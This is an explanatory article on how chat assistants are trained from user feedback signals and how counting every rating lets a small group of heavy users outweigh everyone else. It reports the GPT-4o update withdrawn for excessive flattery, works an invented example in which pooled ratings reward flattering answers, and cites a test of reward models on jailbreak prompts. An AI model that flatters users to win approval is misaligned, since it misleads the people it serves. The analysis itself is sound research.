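# Training AI assistants on user feedback, and the weight it gives to heavy users

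## How chat assistants learn from people, and where users come in

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Companies continue to adjust these models after building them, partly by using what users do, such as clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply, adding a heart to a message, asking a follow-up question or returning the next morning. Any such behaviour that a developer treats as evidence of how good a response was is a user feedback signal.

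Someone who talks to an assistant for hours every day produces far more of these signals than someone who asks it for a recipe once a month, so a developer that counts every message or click equally gives the first person more say over how the next version behaves. A click also records someone's first reaction to a reply, before they have acted on the advice or checked the facts. How much either of these matters depends on where developers use user data in training and how much weight they give it.

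### From base model to assistant

Developers build an assistant in stages. During pretraining, they train a model to predict a huge amount of text by adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. OpenAI says this takes months. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage, but it doesn't reliably answer questions.

Chat assistants learn how to respond to people during post-training. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes this process for ChatGPT, whose GPT-4o model had received five major updates in about a year. Each update begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the base model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them using a set of reward signals, and training then makes higher-rated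 responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

A reward signal is a measure that turns a response into a score. OpenAI considers, among other things, whether responses are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its Model Spec (its published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The company stresses that the choice of signals and the weight given to each shape how the trained model behaves.

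A made-up example shows how much weighting can matter. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan. A frank reply scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for how much users would like it, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy carries 90% of the weight, the frank reply wins by 0.84 to 0.63. With the same scores but equal weights, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.60.

### Reward models

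A program can check some answers, such as the result of a sum, but it cannot directly check whether an answer is helpful. People cannot rate every response while training runs, either. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run at Meta that took about 10,000 steps, with batches of 128 and four candidate responses at a time, which implies several million responses. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate a response, and use its score in place of human ratings.

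The usual training data comes from annotators, people whom the developer pays to judge responses under written guidelines. An annotator sees one prompt with two responses, A and B, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each response a number, r, and the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard statistical model of contests between pairs, turns the two numbers into a probability that the annotator prefers A:

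P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices annotators made. Han and colleagues built their helpfulness reward model this way. They started from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's language model, and replaced the layer that outputs text with one that outputs a score.

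A thumbs-up applies to a single response, whereas in a pairwise comparison the same person judges two answers to the same prompt. The comparison therefore isolates the difference between the answers. A reward model trained on clicks is typically a yes-or-no classifier that estimates the chance that a response will get a thumbs-up. Because the person and the topic vary along with the answer, the model can improve its predictions partly by recognising the kinds of conversation in which people tend to click.

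### Why developers turned to users

One weakness of annotators as a source of preferences is that the developer tells them what to prefer. Han and colleagues argue that the standard method optimises for "proxy preferences defined by researchers", and that annotators can no longer be assumed to represent actual users once an assistant serves people with very different goals and values. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) had already argued that the instructions researchers write for paid workers determine what those workers talk about, and that these topics are unlikely to match what the public wants to talk about, especially as the public's interests change.

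Cost also favors learning from users. Careful annotation is expensive, and the amount available does not grow automatically with the product, whereas people produce conversations and clicks whenever they use a popular assistant.

The drawbacks were also clear from the start. Users may not care enough to give useful ratings, and some try to do damage. Shuster and colleagues were thinking of Microsoft's Tay, a 2016 chatbot that had become a standard warning about hostile users.

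### Before 2025: the case of BlenderBot 3

Learning from users is older than the current assistants. Researchers had applied the idea to web search by 2004, and in 2019 a team built a "self-feeding chatbot", which estimated from users' replies how well it was doing and turned its own conversations into new training data. The best-documented early deployment is BlenderBot 3, a 175-billion-parameter chatbot for open-ended conversation that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. Meta published its data and measurements in more detail than the makers of today's large assistants have in the documents discussed here.

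Every message from the bot had a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down icon. A thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons (off topic, nonsensical, rude, spam or other). The bot then apologised and sometimes asked what it should have done instead. Users shared their conversations for research unless they unticked a box. The bot did not change as people talked to it; the team planned to retrain it in successive large batches.

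Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) report in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* that about 31% of a chatbot's users rated at least one message between August and mid-November 2022, and that the ratings covered about 4% of the bot's messages. Roughly 30% of participants held conversations that the researchers classed as adversarial or toxic.

To check the users' ratings, the team had three crowdworkers (annotators hired online) judge a sample of the same messages. The crowdworkers called 89.7% of the liked messages good, compared with 82.5% of the unrated ones, so a thumbs-up added little information. A thumbs-down added more but was noisy. The crowdworkers approved of only 38.4% of the messages that users had marked off topic, but of 53.2% of those marked nonsensical.

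Xu and colleagues then trained reward models on each kind of data and tested how often they labelled a message correctly.

| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 94,428 thumbs from users | 80.7% |
| The same thumbs, minus unreliable users | 82.0% |
| 22,928 crowdworker judgments | 88.8% |
| Crowdworker judgments plus the filtered thumbs | 89.2% |

A reward model trained on user ratings did worse than one trained on crowdworkers' judgments, even with four times as much data, and adding the user ratings to the crowdworkers' judgments improved accuracy by less than half a percentage point. But the test counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the judgment of three crowdworkers who agreed with one another. This favours data from crowdworkers, and if users' priorities differ from annotators', the test would count some of that difference as error. The experiment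 therefore cannot distinguish careless clicking from legitimate disagreement.

The filter in the second row adjusts the influence of individual people. The team checked each user's ratings against a model's predictions and dropped all the ratings of anyone who disagreed too often, assuming that such a person was careless or hostile. In a benchmark that Shuster and colleagues describe, where half the users were trolls, the best filter combined checks on each user and each message and cut the error rate from 31% to 12%. Such a filter would treat an honest user with unusual tastes much like a troll.

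Users' conversations were more clearly valuable than their ratings. When the team trained a smaller version of the bot on existing public dialogue datasets, the reward model rated 82.9% of its responses good, against 83.3% before. Training on conversations from the deployment, with the reward model labelling all of the bot's messages, raised the figure to 90.4%. Training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, without a reward model to label unrated messages, raised it to only 85.1%, and the responses overlapped less than before with reference answers written by experts. The reward model produced these scores, so they may overstate the gains from methods trained on its labels. The full-size successor, BlenderBot 3x, also did better in the final evaluation, with 94.4% of its responses rated good against 85.3% for the original.

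### What counts as a signal

BlenderBot's thumbs are explicit feedback, a deliberate rating. So are emoji reactions, and so is a choice between two answers that an assistant shows side by side. Implicit feedback is behaviour that a developer reads as a rating although the user did not mean it as one. Han and colleagues mention several examples: whether the user carries on with the conversation, the sentiment of the next message, and whether the user comes back the following day. Asking the assistant to regenerate an answer can serve in the same way, as can the length of a session. (Han and colleagues apply the word "implicit" to heart reactions as well, but a user who holds a finger on a message and selects a heart is rating it on purpose.)

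Implicit signals are plentiful because users give them without extra effort, but this also makes them ambiguous. A long session may mean that the user was absorbed in the conversation or that the assistant needed many attempts to fix a spreadsheet. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small language models nightly on tasks that a separate program had marked as successes based on customers' reactions. In a test with simulated customers who could see the conversation but not whether the task had succeeded, the program read the reactions correctly, but 80% of the resulting lessons still came from failed tasks for which the customer had thanked the assistant. Simulated customers are a weak guide to how often real customers do this, but the same error can occur whenever a user cannot see the outcome. Still, Kongsilp cites work on machine translation in which implicit data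 proved more useful than star ratings.

Han and colleagues suggest choosing signals that are plentiful, correlate with longer-term satisfaction, and are easy to read as positive or negative. They add that in practice selection "often begins with 'vibes'", and checks come afterwards.

### Where the signals enter

User data can affect an assistant through the reward, the prompts, or the decision to launch, and a company can use any one of these without the others.

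User feedback influences an assistant most directly through the reward used in training. The developer trains a reward model on clicks or reactions and counts its score as part of the total reward. Meta did this with heart reactions, and OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025 for excessive flattery.

Users can also influence training through their prompts, even when annotators supply every rating, but this is easier to overlook. Reinforcement learning needs prompts for the model to respond to, and developers take some of them from real conversations, as Han and colleagues did. These prompts determine which situations the model trains on. If a developer samples evenly from its message logs, the people who write the most also supply the most training situations. OpenAI does not describe its sampling rule in its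 account of its updates.

Before launching a promising model that has passed its safety checks, OpenAI runs an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version while others keep the old one. It compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and also weighs offline tests and the impressions of expert testers. The test doesn't change the model's parameters, but a developer that keeps choosing the candidate with better numbers moves its assistant towards whatever raises those numbers, even if clicks are never used as a reward in training. The same feedback can influence both training and launch. Han and colleagues, for example, propose using their reward model for hearts as a training target and, alongside other checks, as a filter on which models to release.

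### Whose conversations developers may use

A company's consumer terms determine whose data it can use for training. OpenAI trains by default on the conversations of people with Free, Plus and Pro accounts, according to its *What if I want to keep my history on*. Users can opt out by switching off "Improve the model for everyone" under Data Controls in the settings, but this only protects new conversations. OpenAI also doesn't train on Temporary Chats. It does not train by default on data from business and education plans or from developers who use its API.

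According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, as of August 2026, when a user gives a response a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, changed its policy on training with users' chats in 2025. The February version of its *Privacy Policy* (2025) ruled out training on chats unless the user opted in or reported the material, for example through a feedback button, or the company's systems flagged it for a safety review. In August, Anthropic announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that people on its Free, Pro and Max plans could now allow training on their chats. Existing users had until October 8 to decide, after which they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic keeps the data of those who agree for five years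 instead of 30 days.

The company presented this as giving users a choice. In *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to online terms, Wheeler (2025) interpreted it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, since chats may be used for training unless the user turns off the option in Claude's privacy settings. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, turning it off keeps new and stored chats out of future training runs but does not affect models that have already trained on them. The policy does not cover incognito chats or commercial accounts.

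At both companies, then, the pool of conversations comes from consumers who turned sharing on or left it on, while ratings can come from any consumer who submits one. By default, most workplace use contributes to neither.

Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that when a user clicks thumbs up or down, the company may store the whole conversation for up to five years and train on it, but separates the feedback from the user's ID before using it. Although this protects privacy, it may make it harder to tell whether a thousand ratings came from a thousand people or from twenty. A developer must know this to count each user equally or to run a filter like BlenderBot's. Anthropic could avoid this problem by limiting each person's ratings before it removes the ID, or by keeping an anonymous code for each rater, but its published terms do not make clear whether it does either.

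## Who leaves feedback and who talks the most

The number of ratings a user gives equals the number of replies they receive multiplied by the share they rate, so both factors affect how many people a set of ratings comes from. Several studies measure one of these factors, but hardly any measure both for the same people.

### Few replies get a rating

About 0.1% of Meta AI's messages receive a Love (heart) reaction, according to Han and colleagues. Thumbs were more common, though still rare, in Cider Chat, a coding assistant that Google's developers use internally. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covers 372 of its users over nine weeks. They rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, across about 6,300 conversations. BlenderBot 3's users rated about 4% of messages, but they were trying out a public research project.

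Despite these low shares, many people seem to rate answers occasionally, though almost nobody does so routinely. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, of whom 400 said they had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down at some point and 152 had also written a comment. Of the 331 who had given feedback after regenerating an answer, only 25 said they did so every time. The survey relies on memory, and people who agree to fill in surveys may also be more willing to click. Still, its results fit the BlenderBot figures, where 31% of users rated at least one message.

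### Which replies people choose to rate

Occasional clicks would do little harm if they were random, but Han and colleagues found that Meta's hearts clustered in recommendations, personal writing and what the company calls "AI bonding", and that people often used them to end a conversation warmly. The hearted messages the team read were mostly encouraging replies, farewells and factual answers that users seemed to think were correct. Hearts miss people who get what they need and leave without clicking, such as someone who gets a working spreadsheet formula and closes the window.

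Thumbs ratings of Claude's replies probably over-represent the extremes. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses some of these ratings, describes the raters as self-selected and suggests that they click more often when a reply is notably helpful or notably bad. This is a reasonable caution, but it hasn't been measured. The study uses rated conversations to look at changes over time because Anthropic keeps them longer than ordinary ones, so the same selection also affects what researchers can learn about long-term trends.

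Researchers who study online reviews have dealt with this problem for much longer. *Less Can Be More* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2023) groups the distortions into three kinds. People mostly choose things they expect to like, they are more likely to rate when they feel strongly, and they differ in how they use the rating scale. The paper cites work by Hu and colleagues, who found that product reviews follow a J-shaped distribution, with many top marks and a smaller cluster of very low ones. It also cites a study that found Airbnb guests were more likely to leave a review after good service.

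Statisticians call data like user ratings "missing not at random" because whether a person leaves a rating depends on what the rating would be. As a result, the average visible rating differs from the average opinion. Collecting more ratings in the same way makes the average more precise but does not remove this bias.

Asking for ratings can reach people who would never volunteer one. Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, requests a star rating on 5% of responses. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports that 84.3% of the ratings were four stars, the maximum, while 10.8% were three, 3.1% two and 1.6% one. The ratings have no second peak at one star. This may be because requests draw in contented people who would otherwise stay silent, or because people who dislike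 a chatbot leave before the app asks. Users can also ignore the request, so the sample is still partly self-selected.

Two people rating the same reply may mean different things by their clicks. Sun and colleagues analysed 3.9 million film ratings from 6,724 active users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They called users pessimistic if more than 30% of their ratings were three stars or lower, and optimistic otherwise. They trained a recommender that predicts a person's taste from people with similar ratings, once on everyone and once on each group separately. For pessimists, separate training raised the share of good suggestions among the top eight from 27.4% to 32.3%. For optimists it made almost no difference, at 66.9% and 66.8%.

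The more lenient majority's ratings made the predictions worse for the stricter minority. Two other kinds of recommender did not improve significantly when the two groups were separated, so the effect depends on the method. A reward model trained on pooled thumbs could face a similar problem, because a thumbs-up from someone who likes everything counts the same as one from someone who rarely gives one.

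### A small group does much of the talking

The companies that run the large assistants publish little about how use is divided among their users, so much of the public evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations with free chatbots. The Allen Institute for AI hosted these chatbots on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They ran on OpenAI's models and required no account. Visitors agreed to let the institute publish their chats, and they are identified in the data only by a hashed IP address, a scrambled version of the network address their device was using.

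Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, studied the 573,453 English conversations in the first release, which covers April 2023 to May 2024. They had a language model read the first three exchanges of each conversation and decide whether the user was asking for fiction, which they defined to include roleplay, fan fiction and erotica. They checked the model against 300 conversations they had labelled by hand. In that sample, 97% of the conversations the model marked as fiction were fiction, and it identified 94% of all the fiction conversations.

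The model labelled 195,271 conversations in the WildChat sample, or 34%, as fiction. But 2% of the users who had these conversations produced more than 80% of them. When the researchers allowed only one conversation per user across the whole sample, so that each user counted equally, fiction's share fell to 7.1%.

To reduce double counting, Gupta and colleagues merged addresses in the same state that had sent nearly identical prompts, which turned 12,947 addresses into an estimated 10,082 users. By that estimate, the 2% is at most about 200 people, who together had more than 156,000 conversations.

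Many of these conversations were near copies. Among users with at least two fiction conversations, about 42% of the average user's opening prompts were repetitive, compared with 69% for the most active 2% and 85% for the ten most active users. The most prolific user started almost the same video game scene thousands of times over several months. Gupta and colleagues think that many such users enjoy getting endless variations, although some may have been dissatisfied with the results. These two explanations have opposite implications for a developer that treats repeated requests as implicit feedback.

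*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) covers a later and larger release, WildChat-4.8M, with about 2.6 million users and 4.7 million conversations. Nearly 95% of users had just one conversation, and around 99% had fewer than ten. Only 837 had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. A random sample of 300 of these averaged 418 conversations. If the rest were similar, these 837 users, about 0.03% of the total, produced roughly 7% of the conversations.

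### Are the heavy users people?

IP addresses are an unreliable way to count people. Hundreds of people in an office or university can share one address, while someone who moves between home, work and a café will appear as several light users. Karnam and colleagues report a mean of 1.8 conversations per user with a standard deviation of 247.9, which is possible only if at least one address had more than 30,000 conversations. That looks much more like a script or a shared connection than a person.

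Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) tried to remove shared networks from WildChat-4.8M by dropping every address that appeared with more than three countries, states or languages, and every address with more than 161 conversations. This removed 3,099 addresses (less than 0.2%) and 677,000 conversations (about a fifth). They also found bursts of near-identical requests, for example to translate text or pick out names, which suggested automated use. They removed most of this traffic by leaving out everything from September 2024 onwards.

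The limit of 161 would also exclude any real person as active as Karnam and colleagues' average power user. Some of the heavy users in one study would therefore be classed as shared networks in another. The stories in Gupta and colleagues' data suggest that at least some of the busiest addresses belong to individuals. One user wrote more than 900 fiction conversations over eleven months, returning to the same invented characters and changing small details, which is hard to explain as the work of a crowd or a script. Gupta and colleagues' sample also ends before the period that Hicke and Tomlinson left out. Heavy users' exact share of activity remains uncertain, but its concentration probably isn't just an artefact of identifying users by IP address.

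This concentration may be higher in WildChat than in ordinary assistants. WildChat's chatbots were free, had looser usage limits than a normal account, and were hosted on a website for people interested in machine learning. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may also have attracted people who wanted explicit or prohibited material.

Chai's figures come from a commercial app with millions of daily users, but they cover conversations, not people. Irvine and colleagues looked at 531,044 conversations on October 25, 2022. Half had ten or fewer messages, 1.2% had more than 500, and 0.1% had more than 5,000. If these rounded percentages are right, the longest 0.1% contained at least as many messages as the shortest half combined, because out of every 1,000 conversations, on average, one had more than 5,000 messages and the shortest 500 had at most 5,000 in total.

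Conversations become rarer with length, roughly following a power law with a slope of −1.8, so a conversation ten times as long is about 63 times rarer. A perfect power law this shallow has no finite average. A sample's average keeps jumping as longer conversations turn up, which makes it nearly useless for comparing two chatbots. Chai therefore averaged only conversations of up to 100 messages. The company did this for statistical reasons, but the limit also stopped its most absorbed users from dominating the measure.

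Money also affects who can become a heavy user. Chai limited people without a subscription to 70 messages a day, and the number of conversations in the data spikes at exactly that length. So a conversation of several thousand messages required either a paid plan or many days of free use.

### What heavy users do differently

If heavy users wanted the same things as everyone else, their larger share of the data would matter much less. Hicke and Tomlinson tested whether they do, using conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, where account logins and cookies identify people more reliably than IP addresses do. The number of days each person used Copilot also followed a power law, with a sharper drop among the heaviest users. The researchers sampled about 250 users for each number of active days from 1 to 49, plus a group with 50 or more. The sample contained 11,905 users and 812,650 conversations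 from April to September 2024.

The table shows the share of conversations on selected topics for Copilot's least and most active users, with WildChat's least active users for comparison.

| Topic | Copilot, active 1–10 days | Copilot, active 26+ days | WildChat, active 1–10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Professional writing | 1.0% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
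| Entertainment | 4.8% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Small talk | 2.4% | 1.5% | 2.4% |

Copilot's heavy users did more programming and writing than its light users and asked less about travel. They also sent more messages per conversation and wrote longer sentences. Most of these differences were already present in their first conversations, and individuals changed little over time, so experience with the product does not explain most of the gap. WildChat's overall mix of topics was closer to that of Copilot's heavy users than its light users, which supports the view that the dataset over-represents enthusiasts.

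Hicke and Tomlinson deliberately sampled similar numbers of people from each level of activity, so their data is good for comparing groups but not for estimating heavy users' share of Copilot's total traffic.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, compared emotional use of ChatGPT among heavy users and others. It studied people who used Advanced Voice Mode, in which users speak to the assistant and it answers aloud. Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 users by voice messages on any day joined the "power user" group and stayed in it for the rest of the study. The control group was a random sample of Advanced Voice Mode users.

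An automated system then checked the transcripts for emotional cues, such as the user seeking support or the assistant calling the user by a pet name, without anyone reading the conversations. Power users' conversations triggered every check more often than the control group's did, and some, including the one for pet names, more than twice as often. But even among power users, emotional use was concentrated in a minority. Of the roughly 6,000 who spoke mainly English, most triggered a typical check in fewer than 1% of their conversations or not at all, while a small number in the top tenth triggered it in more than half.

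In a survey of 4,076 people, 1,743 of them power users, the power users were slightly more likely to regard ChatGPT as a friend, but most people in both groups did not. The survey was voluntary and appeared only on the website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones.

Phang and colleagues chose voice users because they expected more emotional use among them, and an earlier check had found most of the cues to be 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. The study is therefore weak evidence about typical text users. It does suggest that there is no single kind of heavy user, since most of the people in its power-user group showed few signs of emotional attachment. (The researchers also ran a randomised trial, which is a better guide to what heavy use does to people.)

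### From messages to ratings

None of these studies shows how ratings on a consumer assistant are distributed across its users. Even if a small group sends most of the messages, it may not leave most of the ratings. Suppose one person receives 2,000 replies a month and rates one in a thousand, while another receives 20 and rates one in ten. Both leave two ratings. Heavy users dominate the ratings only if their extra messages more than make up for any tendency to rate a smaller share of replies.

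The clearest published counts of feedback per person come from a small specialist tool. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial in which the researchers asked participants for feedback on every analysis they completed. The 11 participants submitted 96 pieces of feedback over 111 conversations. The busiest gave 16 over 16 conversations, and the least busy gave 5 over 5. When nearly everyone complies with such a request, the amount of feedback each person gives closely matches how much they use the tool. Consumer apps rely on volunteered feedback, so the trial is weak evidence about them.

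Long conversations do seem to produce more of another kind of feedback, in which the user writes a correction or complaint in the next message. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found that conversations containing such feedback averaged 5.5 turns, compared with 2 across all of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset of a million chats. Part of this gap is inevitable, since a user can't comment on a reply before getting one, and each further turn is another chance to comment. For the same reason, people who talk at length are likely to give more of this feedback, even if they are no more critical than others.

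People who react warmly may also stay longer. Han and colleagues found that new Meta AI users who gave hearts to a larger share of replies on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in their second week, after accounting for how many prompts they sent that day. This doesn't show whether long-standing users keep reacting at the same rate.

Karnam and colleagues have already collected data that could help fill the gap. European data protection law entitles people to a copy of their personal data from a company, and the copy ChatGPT users receive lists the responses they have rated. The researchers paid 300 users to donate their conversations and offered another dollar for that list. Their published findings cover what people discuss, how they relate to ChatGPT and who steers the conversation. Comparing the number of ratings on each donated list with the number of messages that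 person sent would show whether heavier users rate more or fewer responses. However, everyone in the sample had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so the comparison would cover only fairly heavy users, not people who use ChatGPT once a month.

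## How counting every message gives heavy users more weight

Outsiders do not know how unevenly people rate a large assistant, but they can work out the effect of a given unevenness from how developers train reward models. Han and colleagues used a million examples to train a model to predict whether a Meta user would leave a heart on a response. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the response, and a label of 1 if the user left a heart or 0 if not. Nothing in the example identified the user, so the trained model gives a response the same score whoever is reading it, even if readers disagree about it.

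Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this kind of missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the reward model. Their examples include the day of the week, the instructions a rater followed and who the rater was. A reward model has to average over hidden context, and the average depends on how often each kind of person appears in the data.

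### What a pooled reward model learns

A yes-or-no reward model usually learns by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives a lower probability to what actually happened. Suppose a response has N ratings, k of them positive, and the model predicts a probability q that a user will approve. The total penalty is

−k log q − (N − k) log(1 − q)

and it is smallest when q = k/N. The best possible score is just the share of ratings that are positive.

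To see whose approval this share reflects, split the ratings by user. Say that user u has rated response y to prompt x n_u times and approves of it with probability p_u. Over many ratings, the score approaches

score(x, y) = Σ n_u(x, y) · p_u(x, y) / Σ n_u(x, y)

where both sums run over all users. Each person's opinion counts in proportion to the number of ratings they gave. This is per-message weighting. Per-user weighting replaces every n_u with 1, which gives the plain average of people's opinions. (Hardly any two users receive exactly the same reply, so in practice x and y stand for a kind of request and a kind of answer that the reward model learns to recognise across conversations.)

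Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a model fitted to numerical scores by least squares also converges to the average over the hidden context, weighted by how often each context occurs in the data, so the result does not depend on cross-entropy. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, describe the same problem for systems that suggest films or products. Ideally, such a system would minimise its average error over every pair of user and item, but training minimises the average error over recorded interactions. Popular items therefore influence the model more than obscure ones, and Chen, Dong and colleagues note that active users likewise influence it more than less active ones.

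What counts as a rating also matters. Meta labelled a reply without a heart 0, so n_u in its data is closer to the number of replies a person received than to the number of hearts they left. If Meta sampled those replies evenly, someone who talks all day and never leaves a heart still has a great deal of influence, because they lower the score of every kind of reply they receive. In a dataset of thumbs that leaves out unrated replies, the same person has no influence at all. (Meta also repeated hearted examples until they made up 10% of the data. This multiplies the odds for every response by the same factor, so it doesn't change their order.)

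### An invented population

In a made-up example, an assistant is rated by 980 light users, who each give one rating, and 20 heavy users, who each give 100. The heavy users are 2% of the 1,000 raters but give 2,000 of the 2,980 ratings, or 67%. The assistant can answer a common kind of request in a flattering way or a plain way, and heavy users give 67% of the ratings for each.

| Approval | Flattering answer | Plain answer |
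|---|---|---|
| Light users | 40% | 60% |
| Heavy users | 90% | 50% |
| Average per user | 41.0% | 59.8% |
| Average per message | 73.6% | 53.3% |

Most of these people prefer the plain answer, but a reward model trained on the pooled ratings scores the flattering one 20 points higher. Flattery wins once heavy users supply more than a third of the ratings, because their preference for it (40 points) is twice as strong as the light users' preference for plainness (20 points). In this population, heavy users pass that threshold at 25 ratings each. If they gave only ten each, they would supply 17% of the ratings, and the plain answer would win by 58.3% to 48.5%.

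At least one developer considers such an imbalance large enough to act on. In *InitGen*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system for the phone maker OPPO, whose Xiaobu Assistant has more than 150 million monthly users. The assistant suggests questions when people open it and learns from their clicks. They write that highly active users account for a disproportionate share of the feedback, though they cite earlier work and give no figures of their own. They reduce the weight of records from the groups that click most.

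### Comparisons and the Borda count

Pooling side-by-side comparisons also averages over people, but in a different way. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the other candidate answers.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that answers that win more often must end up with higher scores. Training adjusts each answer's score until the number of wins the model predicts for it matches the number it actually had, and raising a score always raises the predicted wins. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

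The theory also assumes that each annotator counts equally. For Halpern and colleagues, the chance that A beats B is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers A. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves the same theorem using the fraction of annotators who prefer A, and the example dataset in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) comes from picking a random annotator for each question. When a developer collects comparisons from a product, it samples comparisons rather than people. The result is still a Borda election, but a user who supplies a hundred comparisons gets a hundred votes.

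Suppose that every light user in the invented population prefers the plain answer and every heavy user prefers the flattering one. The flattering answer then wins 67% of comparisons, although only 2% of users prefer it, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a lead of 0.71 points.

With two answers, the Borda count is a majority vote. With three or more, the favorite answer of a group that supplies most of the comparisons can still lose. Suppose heavy users supply 60% of the comparisons and rank three answers A, B, C, while light users rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so it averages 70% and wins. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a preference for broad acceptability over strong support, and cite the classic complaint that the Borda count rewards bland answers.

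The rule also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the heavy users in this example pretended to like B least, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues present this as a vulnerability of training on human feedback, although they don't measure whether anyone does it. Per-message weighting makes misreporting easier, because a few busy accounts can change a result that would otherwise take a large group to change.

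A comparison also does not record how much the answer matters to the person choosing. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants that asks its users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather see something else, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less. This saves the majority a minor annoyance, but poorer students miss information they may need to afford college. A model fitted to numerical scores would take the size of the benefit into account. The paper proves that comparisons alone, however many there are, do not in general contain enough information to recover the size of the benefit.

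Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on real data, a public set of comparisons from Anthropic. Raters had judged half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and half by which was less harmful, and the reward model's training data did not indicate which standard applied. The team measured how often the model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into misbehaving. A model trained only on the helpfulness half did so 52.4% of the time, one trained only on the harmlessness half 3.7%, and one trained on both 25.1%. The hidden context here was the raters' instructions rather than their identity, and the team did not vary the proportions of the two kinds of data. Still, the experiment shows that training a single reward model on both standards can produce a compromise that no rater had applied.

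### Practice on heavy users' prompts

Reinforcement learning gives heavy users influence a second time if a developer samples prompts from message logs with every message equally likely to be chosen. Training optimizes the average score over those prompts, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In the invented population, if messages follow the same pattern as ratings, 20 people write about 86 of the 128 prompts in a batch of the size Meta used. Han and colleagues trained a model to earn hearts using only prompts from Meta's production traffic, but they do not explain how they divided the sample among users.

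In theory, this need not matter. Halpern and colleagues give the formula for the ideal result of training with such a penalty:

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(β · score(x, y))

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. The formula applies to each prompt separately, so the ideal answer to a light user's question stays the same no matter how many questions heavy users ask.

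Real training falls short of this ideal because one set of parameters produces every answer. If practice on one person's requests makes an assistant warmer, more agreeable or more long-winded, some of that change will carry over to the answers everyone else gets. Training also stops after a limited number of steps, so the assistant improves most at the kinds of request it sees most often.

### How the two effects combine

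Whether ratings or prompts do more to favour heavy users depends on how much the reward model can infer about the user from a conversation. The model isn't given the rater's identity, but its input includes the preceding turns, which may reveal what kind of person is rating. Suppose that an assistant must either flatter everyone or flatter no one, and that heavy users send 67% of the prompts. The table shows which habit earns the higher average score in the invented population, and by how many points.

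| Reward model | Prompts sampled by message | Same number of prompts per user |
|---|---|---|
| Sees no difference between users; counts ratings equally | Flattering, by 20.3 | Flattering, by 20.3 |
| Sees no difference between users; counts users equally | Plain, by 18.8 | Plain, by 18.8 |
| Recognises heavy users' conversations | Flattering, by 20.3 | Plain, by 18.8 |

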